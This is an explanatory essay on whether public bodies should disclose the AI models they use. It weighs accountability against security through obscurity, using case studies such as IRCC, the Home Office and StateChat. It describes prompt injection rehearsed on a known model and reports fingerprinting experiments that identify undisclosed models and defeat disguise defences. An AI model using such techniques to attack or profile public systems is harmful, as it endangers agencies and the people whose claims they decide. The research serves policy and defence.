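# Should public institutions disclose which AI models they run?

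## What can be disclosed about an AI system, and who asks for it

Public bodies use AI models to summarise case files, draft letters, answer questions and select applications for closer review. They often buy these models from the same few companies, and many do not say which ones they run. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18% of countries require any disclosure of government AI systems. Whether a public body should have to name its models is a question of both accountability and security. People discussing it also misunderstand each other because "transparency" can mean many different things.

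A Canadian case from February 2026 shows how the question arises. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist at McMaster University with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. According to the refusal letter, her job consisted of wiring control circuits, building robot panels and troubleshooting, none of which she had ever done or claimed to do. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), drawing on the Toronto Star's reporting, reports that the department disclosed in the letter that it had used generative AI (software that composes new text) in reviewing the application. The letter also stated that an officer had verified the content. An earlier IRCC briefing note, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, had ruled out using tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications. The department reopened the file after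 Adé's lawyer asked it to reconsider.

Someone holding such a letter would want to know whether a program produced those duties and, if so, which one. She would also want to know what documents and instructions the program was given, and what the officer checked. She would learn only one of these things from the model's name.

### The model and the system around it

A language model is a program that uses statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a usable boundary between models and systems. A model consists of its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture a computer needs to apply them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for input and output, and the configuration that connects these parts. On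 this definition, the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions an operator places ahead of any user's text, belongs to the system and not to the model.

"Model identity" means the model's supplier, name and version. "Configuration" means the instructions, thresholds, data sources, filters and connected tools that the institution sets up around the model.

A British example shows how much configuration an AI system can involve. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, a public record updated in May 2026, describes a tool that drafts fraud risk assessments for government schemes. Its main model is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accessed through Microsoft's cloud service. An official uploads documents about a scheme, and a Microsoft service blanks out names, addresses and phone numbers. A second OpenAI model converts the text into numerical form so that the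 tool can search it. The tool then selects the most relevant passages from the upload and from seven guidance documents compiled by the authority's experts. GPT-5.2 lists possible frauds and expands on each, using four separate system prompts. If a content filter interrupts the work, the process starts again. A human assessor reviews the resulting spreadsheet. The authority publishes the model's name and version and each prompt's purpose, but not the prompts' wording.

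The same GPT-5.2 model with different prompts and documents would make a different system, with different faults. Courts have already had to distinguish between a model and the system built on it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, the court held the developers of an application called AlienChat responsible for its obscene output, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the system had led the model to produce it.

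A system can also keep its name while the model underneath changes. The US State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 until early 2026, when President Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then moved it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the switch moved the cutoff date of the chatbot's data back from June 2025 to May 2024. Staff who asked about events between those dates might have got a good answer before the switch and a poor one after it. A disclosure that named the tool but not the model would not show this change, and even naming the supplier would miss smaller changes unless the version was included.

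That episode also shows how widely a single supplier's models can spread. Few public bodies could afford to train a large language model, so they rent access from a supplier that sells the same access to other customers. Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that within days of the directive, the Treasury, the federal housing finance agency and the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were also dropping Anthropic's products. A defect in one widely sold model can affect the work of otherwise unrelated offices.

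### A ladder of disclosable items

It helps to set out what a public body could reveal as a ladder, running roughly from the general to the detailed.

1. The fact that it uses AI at all.
2. The system's purpose and its place in the decision: whether it summarises, scores, recommends or decides, and what a human being does afterwards.
3. Model identity.
4. Test results and impact assessments, the latter being documents in which the body sets out the risks to privacy, equality or other rights and how it means to limit them.
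5. Data sources, both those behind the model's training and those the system consults when it runs.
6. Instructions and thresholds, for example the system prompt, or the score above which a claim goes to an investigator.
7. The code of the system, or the model's weights (its trained parameters), with which an outsider could run a copy.
8. Security controls: filters, access rights, monitoring and known weak points.
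9. Logs of individual cases, showing what went in, what came out and what the officer changed.

Institutions do not release these kinds of information in a fixed order. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search country policy information. It published an evaluation of the pilots, including error rates, but *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that it has referred in public only to "a Large Language Model". *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identified the model as GPT-4o. The Public Sector Fraud Authority, by contrast, named its model but withheld the prompts.

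The dispute over the asylum tools involves most levels of disclosure. Open Rights Group objects that the ministry does not tell claimants about the AI, has refused to release the prompts, has blacked out parts of its data protection impact assessments and has no plans for an independent audit. Publishing the name "GPT-4o" would address none of these complaints. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) object that the American federal inventory typically gives each use a single sentence and leaves out the context needed to understand it. Their objection concerns how the inventory explains the purpose of each use, so adding model names would do little to address it, and replying that the government already publishes a list does not answer it.

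Institutions also cannot disclose some items, and an agency asked to publish "the algorithm" may never have seen it. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's record, for example, describes GPT-5.2's architecture only in general terms because OpenAI has not released the specifics.

### Who asks, and what a model's name is worth to them

Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and the system behind it, matters most to the person the decision affects. Knowing which model was used helps her a little, because she or her lawyer can look up its documented weaknesses and ask whether the department has since replaced that version and why. But she cannot learn from the name what happened in her own file. For that she needs the log, or at least the text that the officer read. Illingworth points out that an asylum seeker may correct the record of the interview but may not see the AI's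 summary of it.

A full list of the AI models a government uses is more useful to the wider public than the name of any single model. Voters and legislators could use the list to see how much their government depends on one company, and which other systems to check when that company's model turns out to be faulty.

Journalists and researchers can also obtain the same commercial model and test it. Illingworth rebuilt the prompt that the Home Office had refused to publish, sat a mock asylum interview and ran the prompt on it a hundred times to see how the summaries varied. Such a test is more useful when the tester knows which model to use. But a rebuilt prompt is still a guess at the real configuration, and the ministry can always reply that its own prompt works better.

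An auditor needs the model's name and version to confirm that the test results belong to the model now in service. A judge may need them to decide what further evidence to order, or whether an expert witness has examined the right model. Both can receive the information in confidence, so neither needs it to be published.

The remaining reader of a disclosure is the attacker, who can also obtain the named model and practice on it. He might try prompt injection, which means hiding text in a document so that a model reading it follows his instructions instead of the institution's, and submit the document only once the trick works on his own copy. A dishonest applicant might refine a false claim in the same way. Researchers use the model's name for much the same purpose, to obtain the model and test it, so the dispute is hard to settle by defining terms.

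### The case on each side

Those who favour disclosure start with the people affected, who cannot take their asylum claim or tax return to a competitor and cannot test or contest a system they cannot identify. If an agency discloses the name and version of its model, outsiders can apply what they have learned about that model elsewhere. When someone discovers that a particular version invents facts or mistranslates a language, people outside government can work out which offices were using it and which decisions may need reopening.

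Defenders of secrecy reply that a model's name is of little use to a person appealing a decision but may be very useful to an attacker. They argue that an attacker needs to succeed only once, that the agency cannot repair a model that belongs to its supplier, and that nobody can withdraw a published name. They also cite the mosaic effect, the risk that pieces of information which are harmless alone become harmful when combined. An attacker might learn the model from one document, the filter from another and the data source from a third. Another concern is gaming, where people change what they report or do to get a better result from a known rule. The British government's guidance to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) gives the example of a user who changes his behaviour to avoid triggering a fraud warning. This concern applies most directly to disclosing thresholds and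 data sources. It is less clear how far it applies to the name of a general-purpose model, and the same guidance advises officials that they can usually address it by choosing carefully what detail to publish.

Commercial confidentiality is a ground for withholding information that is separate from security. A supplier may want to keep rivals from seeing its contract terms or trade secrets about how it built a product. A small firm may not want customers to know that its product adds little to a larger company's model. The argument is strongest for code, weights and prices, and looks weaker for the name of a model on general sale. Not every large supplier insists on secrecy. In IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*, a Google executive said that the company does not disclose agencies' uses of its tools, so that government leaders keep "full authority" to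 do so themselves.

### Requests, exemptions, registers and closed audits

Freedom-of-information law gives any member of the public a right to request records that a public body holds. The body must release them or cite a legal ground for refusing. The right covers only existing records, so an office that never asked its contractor which model version it was getting may have nothing to release. The right also depends on someone knowing enough to ask. Some countries have added duties specific to algorithms. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, which Sanders and Schneier regard as arguably the international gold standard, opens the algorithms behind automated administrative decisions to records requests. It also requires agencies to notify the people affected and let them appeal to a human reviewer.

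The grounds for refusal are called exemptions. They typically protect national security, law enforcement, tax collection, personal data and commercial interests. In Britain, some exemptions carry a prejudice test, which requires the body to show that disclosure would cause, or would be likely to cause, real harm to the protected interest. Exemptions apply to particular information rather than whole subjects, so a body can often black out one passage and release the rest. The most complete refusal is to neither confirm nor deny that the information exists. The British tax authority gave this answer to a request about language models. The ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs* (2024) records the refusal, which was later successfully appealed.

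An algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms and AI systems they use, without anyone having to request the information. The largest registers hold thousands of entries. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) sets out two tiers for the British register, a short plain description for the general public and fuller sheets for specialists such as journalists and academics. The second tier has fields for each model's name and version. Officials may redact a field on grounds derived from freedom-of-information exemptions and briefly explain why, which the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* treats as better than publishing no record. Registers elsewhere require different information. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, warn that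 public information does not by itself make a system contestable, and found that registers seldom require an explanation of how a person can appeal. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) notes that registers also lack a field for attaching a model card, a structured document on a model's intended uses, performance and limits. An attached card could give experts further detail that lay readers could skip.

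In a closed audit, a court, regulator or auditor inspects material that a public body will not publish, without releasing it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) proposes a related arrangement in which researchers and civil society groups would examine government AI systems in secure environments, much as statistical agencies already let scholars work on sensitive personal records. This could open prompts, thresholds and even case logs to outside scrutiny, but the public would have to rely on the inspector's competence and independence, and on somebody commissioning the inspection. Nobody has commissioned one for the asylum tools. The reason given, Illingworth reports, is that they are "still in early deployment and iteration".

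## Theories of when secrecy protects a system

Security engineers debated whether to keep designs secret long before the question arose for AI models. Most now distrust security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. They still guard passwords and encryption keys closely, but they object to making a system's safety depend on facts that many people have to know and nobody can easily change.

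### Keys and designs

The distinction between keeping a system secret and keeping its key secret goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist. His *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that the correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it at will. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the system's tables, code dictionaries and machines, as distinct from the key. So many people had to carry these that any engagement might expose them, even if every clerk was loyal. He therefore condemned the code dictionary that the French army was using and urged the war ministry to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring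 countries could copy.

Kerckhoffs also told a story about how little protection the ministry's methods gave. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch arrived on a Sunday, when the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces for students. Under the heading "open design", they wrote that protection should never depend on the ignorance of attackers, but on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a whole mechanism. They argued that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without endangering it, that a sceptical user can check that the system is good enough for his purposes, and that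 nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. In a footnote, they recorded a dissent common among people used to military security, who agreed that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance but still wanted to hide its design, because secrecy might make breaking in harder and increase the risk of getting caught.

Both works permit secret keys because a key is short, few people need it, and its owner can replace it after a leak. Petitcolas (2023) makes the more general point in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret is a potential source of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe say in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget the part about replacement.

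It therefore helps to sort the parts of an AI system by how many people must know them and how quickly the institution could replace them after a leak. The passwords and access tokens that connect an agency to its supplier are plainly keys. The model's name looks much more like part of a design. The supplier, the contractor, the technical staff and probably the procurement office all know it, and after a leak the agency can restore secrecy only by changing models. That is possible but can have drawbacks, as when the US State Department switched to a model with older data.

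System prompts and thresholds are harder to classify because they only partly resemble keys. An agency can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, and few people need to read it. But a key is an arbitrary string, and the choice of string doesn't affect applicants, whereas a threshold helps determine who gets investigated. The agency therefore cannot change a threshold at random, and the people affected have reasons to see it that nobody has for seeing a password. The nearest thing to a key in the decision process itself may be a random selection of cases for manual checking, since the agency can draw a new one every day without altering the rules for anyone.

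### Swire's conditions for useful secrecy

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, wanted to know why soldiers and programmers had opposite rules about secrecy. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of his model, begins with the example of a pit in a path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit works well against a trespasser who has never been there. Swire starts with how well a hidden defence stops a first attack, then asks what makes later attacks different.

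Repeated attacks make secrecy less effective because a hidden defense rarely works twice against the same attacker. Armies seldom attack a walled city, but hackers can easily probe a computer system thousands of times. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. Someone with one copy would hardly dare to tamper with it, while someone with many copies could try each way in turn. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker does not need many copies, since he can run one program as often as he likes. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) preserves their exchange, in which Swire answered that this objection fails when the software runs on someone else's machine and the attacker has no continuous access to it.

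Knowing a model's name could help an attacker practise. A fraudster who can submit only one claim faces something close to a first attack. If he knows which model the agency runs, he can practise on it beforehand, so his real claim is no longer his first attempt. His practice will still be imperfect, because he lacks the agency's prompts, filters and data. And if only a handful of models are plausible candidates, he can practise on all of them without knowing which one the agency uses.

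Repetition helps attackers only if they learn from it. Attackers discover a hidden pit when one of them falls in, but a hidden camera can film a burglar every night without his noticing. Swire therefore treats surveillance as the clearest case for secrecy. AI systems differ in a similar way. A public chatbot answers at once, so anyone can see which wordings get past its filter. A claimant who never sees his fraud score learns much less, perhaps only whether an investigator called. Learning is also the hardest part of Swire's model to measure. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire ranks his variables only as high or low, and Swire agreed in a reply on the blog that attackers' learning is often hard to estimate.

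When attackers communicate, what one learns spreads to the rest. Swire's example is a video game whose secrets appear on websites almost as soon as it goes on sale. But security experts told him that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow a script they do not understand and give up when one step fails. He therefore granted that obscurity has a "practical, albeit limited, benefit".

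The defender can also change the defence. If the owner fills in old pits and digs new ones at random, an attacker's old map is useless and each attack is again a first attack. Swire suggested shipping software in many slightly different versions for the same reason. An agency could likewise vary its filters or its random checks, though changing the model itself would mean testing the whole system again. The agency also needs to know when a change is due, but a secret may stop protecting it long before anyone there finds out. Aitel (2004) pointed out that an owner notices a stolen chair but may not notice that someone has hacked his computer.

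Swire's 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The programmers' preference for openness is right when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the soldiers' preference for secrecy is right when it mainly helps attackers. If a disclosure helps both sides, the two effects have to be weighed, and if it helps neither, the facts are effectively public already. Defenders gain most when many third parties use the product and nobody can alert them privately or order them to fix it. This describes commercial AI models fairly well. A ministry can warn its own offices about a faulty model by internal memo, but it has no such channel to every council, court and hospital that rents the same model, or to the lawyers of the people affected.

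Swire also doubted that agencies would judge the matter well themselves. The 2001 draft argues that organisations without market competitors, especially government agencies, have strong incentives to hide more about computer security than is good for society. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) returns to incentives, and Cybersecurity Wiki's outline of the article lists the weak constraints on government secrecy as a separate topic. It also separates the security motive for hiding information from the competitive one, which is useful when a supplier's wish for confidentiality is presented to the public as a security concern. An agency may still be right that a particular disclosure is dangerous, but its claim is weak evidence because it would have reasons to make that claim even if the disclosure were safe.

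### When openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that advocates of open and closed systems had both overlooked a symmetry. He starts from a standard result about software testing. Testers find the common faults first, so the faults that remain are increasingly rare. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test causes a failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality.

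Suppose the owner now hides the source code, so that every fault takes λ times as long to find. This slows attackers and testers equally, so t hours of testing remove only as many faults as t/λ hours would have removed before. The weaker testing alone would raise the failure rate from K/t to λK/t, but the remaining faults are also λ times harder to find, which brings the rate back to K/t. Opening the code reverses both effects, so the rate is again unchanged.

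The result holds only if there are enough faults for statistics to work, people test at random, someone repairs the faults that testers find, and hiding the code hinders testers and attackers equally. Anderson expected real systems to break these assumptions, and later complained in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005) that some readers had taken him to mean open systems are no better than closed ones. He knew of vendors who repaired faults only after television publicity, including one that had nine months' notice of a flaw and spent that time arguing about which department was to blame.

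He also showed that a very large number of rare faults favours the attacker. If a system has a million faults, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing, an attacker will find one after about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a one in a thousand chance of having found that fault first. Language models may well be in this position, since an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in countless ways.

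The symmetry does not apply well to the name of a commercial model, and this gives each side of the dispute an argument. The supplier's testers and other customers keep finding faults in the model whether or not a tax office discloses that it uses it, so the office's silence does little to slow the model's repair. This favours secrecy. But silence also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in the office's own configuration, which the supplier's other customers do not use, and this favours disclosure.

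### From computer security to AI transparency

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask how much of computer security's experience with secrecy carries over to AI. They concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can protect it, because an attacker first has to find out how it works. But they object to relying on secrecy, because owners who do so tend to feel safer than they are, and because decades of experience suggest that closed development leads to weaker designs.

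They draw three lessons for AI. Developers should publish a threat model, which states the dangers a system is meant to withstand and, just as important, those it is not. Developers should also invite outsiders to look for faults and agree on a procedure for reporting them, usually by telling the developer privately first and publishing later. Where people cannot opt out of a technology, as with policing or welfare systems, transparency should be built into public institutions even if few users ask for it or could understand the details. Most people cannot check an encryption standard, for example, but they benefit because specialists can check it.

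Hall, Mundahl and Park identify limits to the comparison with security and do not call for publishing everything. Security engineers can normally separate a system's design from the private data it handles, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so opening the design fully may expose personal information. Hall, Mundahl and Park also know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful once people know what it measures, as happens when people game a published rule. These difficulties concern training data and scoring criteria, so they give little reason to hide the name of a general-purpose model.

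### What naming a model adds to the risk

A simple formula brings these arguments together. Suppose attackers make N attempts against an agency's system. An attempt succeeds with probability p1 if the attacker knows which model he faces and p0 if he does not. When the agency stays silent, the attacker still identifies the model with probability q, through a leak, a tender document or the text that the system produces. The success rate under silence is therefore qp1 + (1 − q)p0. If the agency names the model, the rate is simply p1. Subtracting one from the other and multiplying by the number of attempts and by L, the average loss from a success, gives:

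Extra expected loss from naming the model = N(1 − q)(p1 − p0)L

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts (N), of which 5% succeed if the attacker knows the model (p1) and 3% if not (p0). If the institution names the model, 50 attacks succeed. If it stays silent and no attacker can identify the model another way (q = 0), 30 succeed, so naming it adds 20. If attackers would identify it 95% of the time anyway (q = 0.95), 49 succeed under silence, so naming it adds 1. At a loss of £2,000 per successful attack, the secret is worth £40,000 in the first case and £2,000 in the second. All these inputs are invented, but experimenters have measured both q and the gap between p1 and p0, so real figures can replace them.

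The average can mislead because attackers communicate. If one leak informs all of them, q = 0.95 means a 95% chance that the secret is already worthless and a 5% chance that it is still preventing 20 successful attacks. The expected number prevented is still 1, but an agency could go for years without knowing which situation it was in.

The formula also holds fixed some things that disclosure might change. Publishing the name could attract attackers. In the example with q = 0.95, a rise from 1,000 attempts to 1,100 would produce 55 successes instead of 49, so the extra attempts would do more harm than the knowledge itself. Disclosure could also bring in researchers whose warnings lead the agency to improve its defences. If they cut p1 from 5% to 4.5%, only 45 of the original 1,000 attacks would succeed, fewer than the 49 under silence. Disclosure might also change the timing of attacks. *Information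 Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full publication of software flaws sped up attacks, though according to an LSE blog post on the research, they also ended sooner, with about the same total. Finally, the formula counts only losses from attacks, so it leaves out harms such as a wrongly refused benefit that nobody traces to a faulty model.

### Obscurity as one layer among several

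Most defenders of secrecy today would combine it with other defenses, keeping the model's name private while also filtering inputs, limiting access and having officials check the output. This is reasonable, and even advocates of openness sometimes do something similar. Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of Swire's 2006 article notes that open-source security experts use stealth firewalls, which are harder for an outsider to detect. An attacker who does not know the model may have to send more probes, and each one gives the agency a chance to notice him. The delay could also give the agency time to install a fix. If secrecy stops even a few attacks and has no drawbacks, it seems wasteful to give it up.

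The number of attacks that secrecy stops depends on q. In the invented example, secrecy cuts successful attacks from 50 to 30 when nobody can identify the model, which is as effective as a filter that blocks 40% of otherwise successful attacks. When attackers identify the model 95% of the time, secrecy is only as effective as a filter that blocks 2%. A real filter with so small an effect might still be worth having if it had no drawbacks, but secrecy about a public body's model disadvantages claimants, researchers and other users of the model by keeping them from knowing which model it is.

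The agency also has better layers of defence than secrecy. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended giving every program only the privileges it needs. An attacker who manipulates a model that can summarise a claim but cannot approve a payment does less damage, whether or not he knew the model's name. In the formula, this lowers L for every successful attack. Adding further checks lowers both p1 and p0. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled large numbers of AI attackers that vary their methods and learn from failure, and found that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset far larger increases in attack.

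Another, older reply concerns what secrecy does to the defender over time. Crypto-Gram (2003), Bruce Schneier's security newsletter, concedes that the case for hiding flaws is easier to explain to a layman, since criminals cannot use what they do not know. But it argues that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. It gives the example of the researcher Matt Blaze, who had rediscovered a century-old method of defeating master-key locks. Lock designs immune to the method existed but were not common on the market.

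An agency can check how much a system's security depends on obscurity by asking what it would do if the model's name leaked. If it would have to take the system offline, the system relies on the secrecy of its design, which Kerckhoffs warned against. If it would carry on as before, secrecy provides little of the system's protection.

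## Experiments on identifying an undisclosed model and attacking it

The value of keeping a model's name secret depends on how often attackers would identify the model anyway (q in the formula above) and how much more often they succeed once they know it (the gap between p1 and p0). Researchers have measured how often outsiders can identify a chatbot's model. They have also published a lot of data on attacks, but they collected it to compare models, not to test the effect of secrecy.

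How widely the identification results apply depends on how much access outsiders have to a system. Anyone can query a public chatbot. Someone who receives a decision letter can read it but cannot query the system that drafted it. The public may see no output from an internal tool.

### Questioning a public chatbot

Fingerprinting means working out which model is running from the text it produces. Simply asking the chatbot what it is works badly. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models can give their own name, and that those that can usually give only the family and not the version. Many give a wrong name, often because they were trained on text written by another company's model. An operator can also instruct the chatbot to give a false name. *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) used a second model to press chatbots for their names, and identified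 the right model only 32% of the time.

LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini and his co-authors built, identifies models by comparing how they behave. They looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers in much the same way whatever its operator's instructions. Dangerous requests work well because models refuse them in characteristic wording under almost any configuration. Even a wrong answer about the model's own training helps if only one model gives it. A search procedure picked eight questions that worked well together from about fifty candidates. The researchers then trained a small classifier to recognise each model from its eight replies.

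To test the tool, Pasquini and colleagues simulated applications built on 42 model versions. They varied the system prompts and the randomness of the replies, and some applications also retrieved documents or reasoned step by step. None of the test configurations had been used in training. The tool identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. A random guess would be right about 2% of the time. The tool did worst on a version of Meta's Llama 3, which it tended to confuse with a model that another company had adapted from it.

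The 95% figure assumes that the hidden model is one of the 42. Since companies keep releasing new models, the researchers also built a version that stores a signature for each model and can accept new signatures without retraining. It recognised models it had not been trained on about 81% of the time. The tool cannot name a model whose signature has not been recorded, but an additional classifier could tell with 82% accuracy whether a model's signature was missing.

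LLMmap did much worse in a later retest. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) hid 12 newer models behind 18 system prompts, many of them long and written in the style of commercial services. With 27 candidates to choose from, LLMmap named the right model only 36.6% of the time. It reached 57.4% when the researchers cut the candidates to 12 and gave it reference answers collected under many different system prompts. Real services may also refuse questions unrelated to their purpose. A standard filter of this kind rejected LLMmap's questions in 133 of 144 trials.

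Li and his co-authors avoided both problems by asking questions about the chatbot's own subject. Their method asks a shopping assistant, for example, an ordinary question, then asks every candidate model the same question. Each candidate also has to continue the assistant's reply from partway through and answer a follow-up question. The most likely match is the candidate whose text most resembles the assistant's. The method ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and among the top five 92.1% of the time, and the filter rejected only 3 of its 54 questions. Identifying a chatbot took six messages and cost about four cents.

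The top-five figure may be more relevant to security, since an attacker who has narrowed the candidates to five models can practise on all of them.

The success rate would probably be lower on government chatbots, for several reasons. The 27 candidates included no Anthropic model, and only smaller or older ones from OpenAI and Google. The method also assumes that one model answers every question, whereas some services send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Li and colleagues demonstrated the method on only one live service, a programming chatbot that openly named its model, and they identified that model correctly. Other methods did worse in the same comparison. The one from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) was right 48.1% of the time with 27 candidates, and that paper acknowledges that fingerprinting from outputs is less reliable than with access to a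 model's internals.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified models through ordinary conversation instead of test questions. An AI "detective" talked, mostly about customer service and negotiation, with chatbots built on six models. After a few turns, a classifier that looked at vocabulary, punctuation and the length of replies named the right model 98% of the time. It could also tell two sizes of the same OpenAI model apart with 95% accuracy. An agency would find this kind of probing hard to block because nothing in the questions looks suspicious.

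But the classifier chose among only six candidates, far fewer than 27 or 42, and its training and test conversations came from the same collection. It also needed about a thousand labelled conversations for every combination of model and system prompt, which an attacker cannot collect for a prompt he has never seen. White and colleagues also tried to identify the models behind five airlines' real chatbots, but could not check their identifications because the airlines do not disclose their models.

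One experiment tested whether a program could tell that two conversations came from the same airline's assistant. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, the program scored the matching pair higher about 87% of the time, and about 93% when it could draw on fifty conversations. An outsider with such a program might notice that an agency had changed its system without learning what the new system was.

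In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked 165 models for very short answers and recorded how often each answer came up. The method identified a model's family only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It was better at checking whether a service was running a specific model, which is useful to an outsider who already suspects one. At the setting where false matches and missed matches were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. With roughly a hundred short questions, the error rate stayed below 11%.

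So for a public chatbot, q is probably high for any attacker willing to make some effort. A casual attacker may still misidentify the model, and an unusual system prompt or a mixture of models would make mistakes more common. But an agency that opens a chatbot to the public should assume that a determined attacker can identify its model.

### Reading letters and rulings

An attacker can learn nearly as much about which model an institution runs by reading its text as by asking it questions, at least when the text comes straight from the model. Bhardwaj and Mishra trained a classifier on models' answers to general prompts that the attacker had not chosen. It identified the model 70.8% of the time from one text and 79.4% from ten. LLMmap, which relies on specially selected questions, scored between 71.8% and 74.8% in the same tests. Combining the two methods raised the figure to as much as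 86.5%.

Much of what identifies a model's text seems to be its choice of words. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to tell models apart by their text, and it remained almost as accurate after the words of each reply were shuffled at random. This suggests that an official who rearranges a draft without changing its vocabulary would do little to disguise its source.

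Identification can be nearly perfect with a lot of text. In *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had five recent models write 928 books in six languages. The books averaged about 59,000 words each. When the classifiers were trained on 10 to 30 books per model, the best one for a given language often reached or approached a perfect score. Accuracy generally fell when the test books belonged to a new genre or came from a model the classifier had not seen.

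Accuracy fell much further when the language changed. Most of the methods that Greco and colleagues tested scored close to zero when they were trained to identify authors from books in one language and tested on books in another. Classifiers built on multilingual language models kept some of their accuracy. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) reports similar difficulty across unrelated languages and scripts. Someone who wanted to identify the model behind a Finnish tax office's letters might get around this by asking each candidate model to write a few hundred Finnish tax letters and training a classifier on those.

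None of these researchers tested official letters, which are mostly harder to identify than the material they used. A letter may be only a page long, with much of it standard wording that lawyers approved years ago, and an officer may have rewritten the rest. Bhardwaj and Mishra also note that some systems pass text from one model to another, so the result has traits of both. In a related test, White and colleagues had a different model paraphrase every reply before they tried to match conversations to the same chatbot. Their score for a single pair fell by 0.10 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but with ten pairs they reached 0.94. Rewriting seems to weaken a fingerprint without erasing it, so an attacker can partly compensate by collecting more text.

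A single claimant may hold one letter, while a law firm or tax adviser may hold hundreds, and courts publish rulings in bulk. One British tax adviser inferred from the wording of official letters that the tax authority was using AI, though recognising AI text is easier than naming the model that wrote it. The 71% to 79% that Bhardwaj and Mishra measured therefore looks optimistic for one edited letter, but may be realistic for someone with a large collection of lightly edited ones.

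### Tools with no visible output

Fingerprinting requires text, so it cannot identify a model whose output stays inside the institution. The fraud authority's risk tool produces a spreadsheet for an assessor, and asylum seekers do not see the Home Office's AI summaries of their interviews. A tool that only ranks claims for investigators reveals even less.

Secrecy is most likely to work for internal tools. An attacker would have to rely on other sources, such as a tender document, a supplier's announcement, a records request or an employee who talks. Such sources were enough for Open Rights Group to name the model behind the asylum tools. No experiment can establish a general value of q for internal tools, because q depends on how well each agency and its suppliers keep their documents private. An agency that wants to rely on secrecy would need to check what it has already published, including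 contracts and job advertisements.

### Disguising the model

An operator could try to disguise a model's style. Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence that checked each reply for the name of a model or supplier and for stock refusal phrases. It replaced any reply containing one of these with either a fixed sentence or a reply from another model chosen at random. Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and the replies from other models worked better because they actively misled the classifier.

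The protection disappeared when the researchers switched to other kinds of questions. The defence would also be hard to extend to every kind of question, because almost any exchange reveals something about the model. LLMmap still reached about 90% accuracy using thirty everyday requests drawn at random from a public collection. An agency cannot block such requests without blocking ordinary users. Pasquini and his co-authors conclude that hiding a model completely would probably require changing its behaviour so much that it became less useful.

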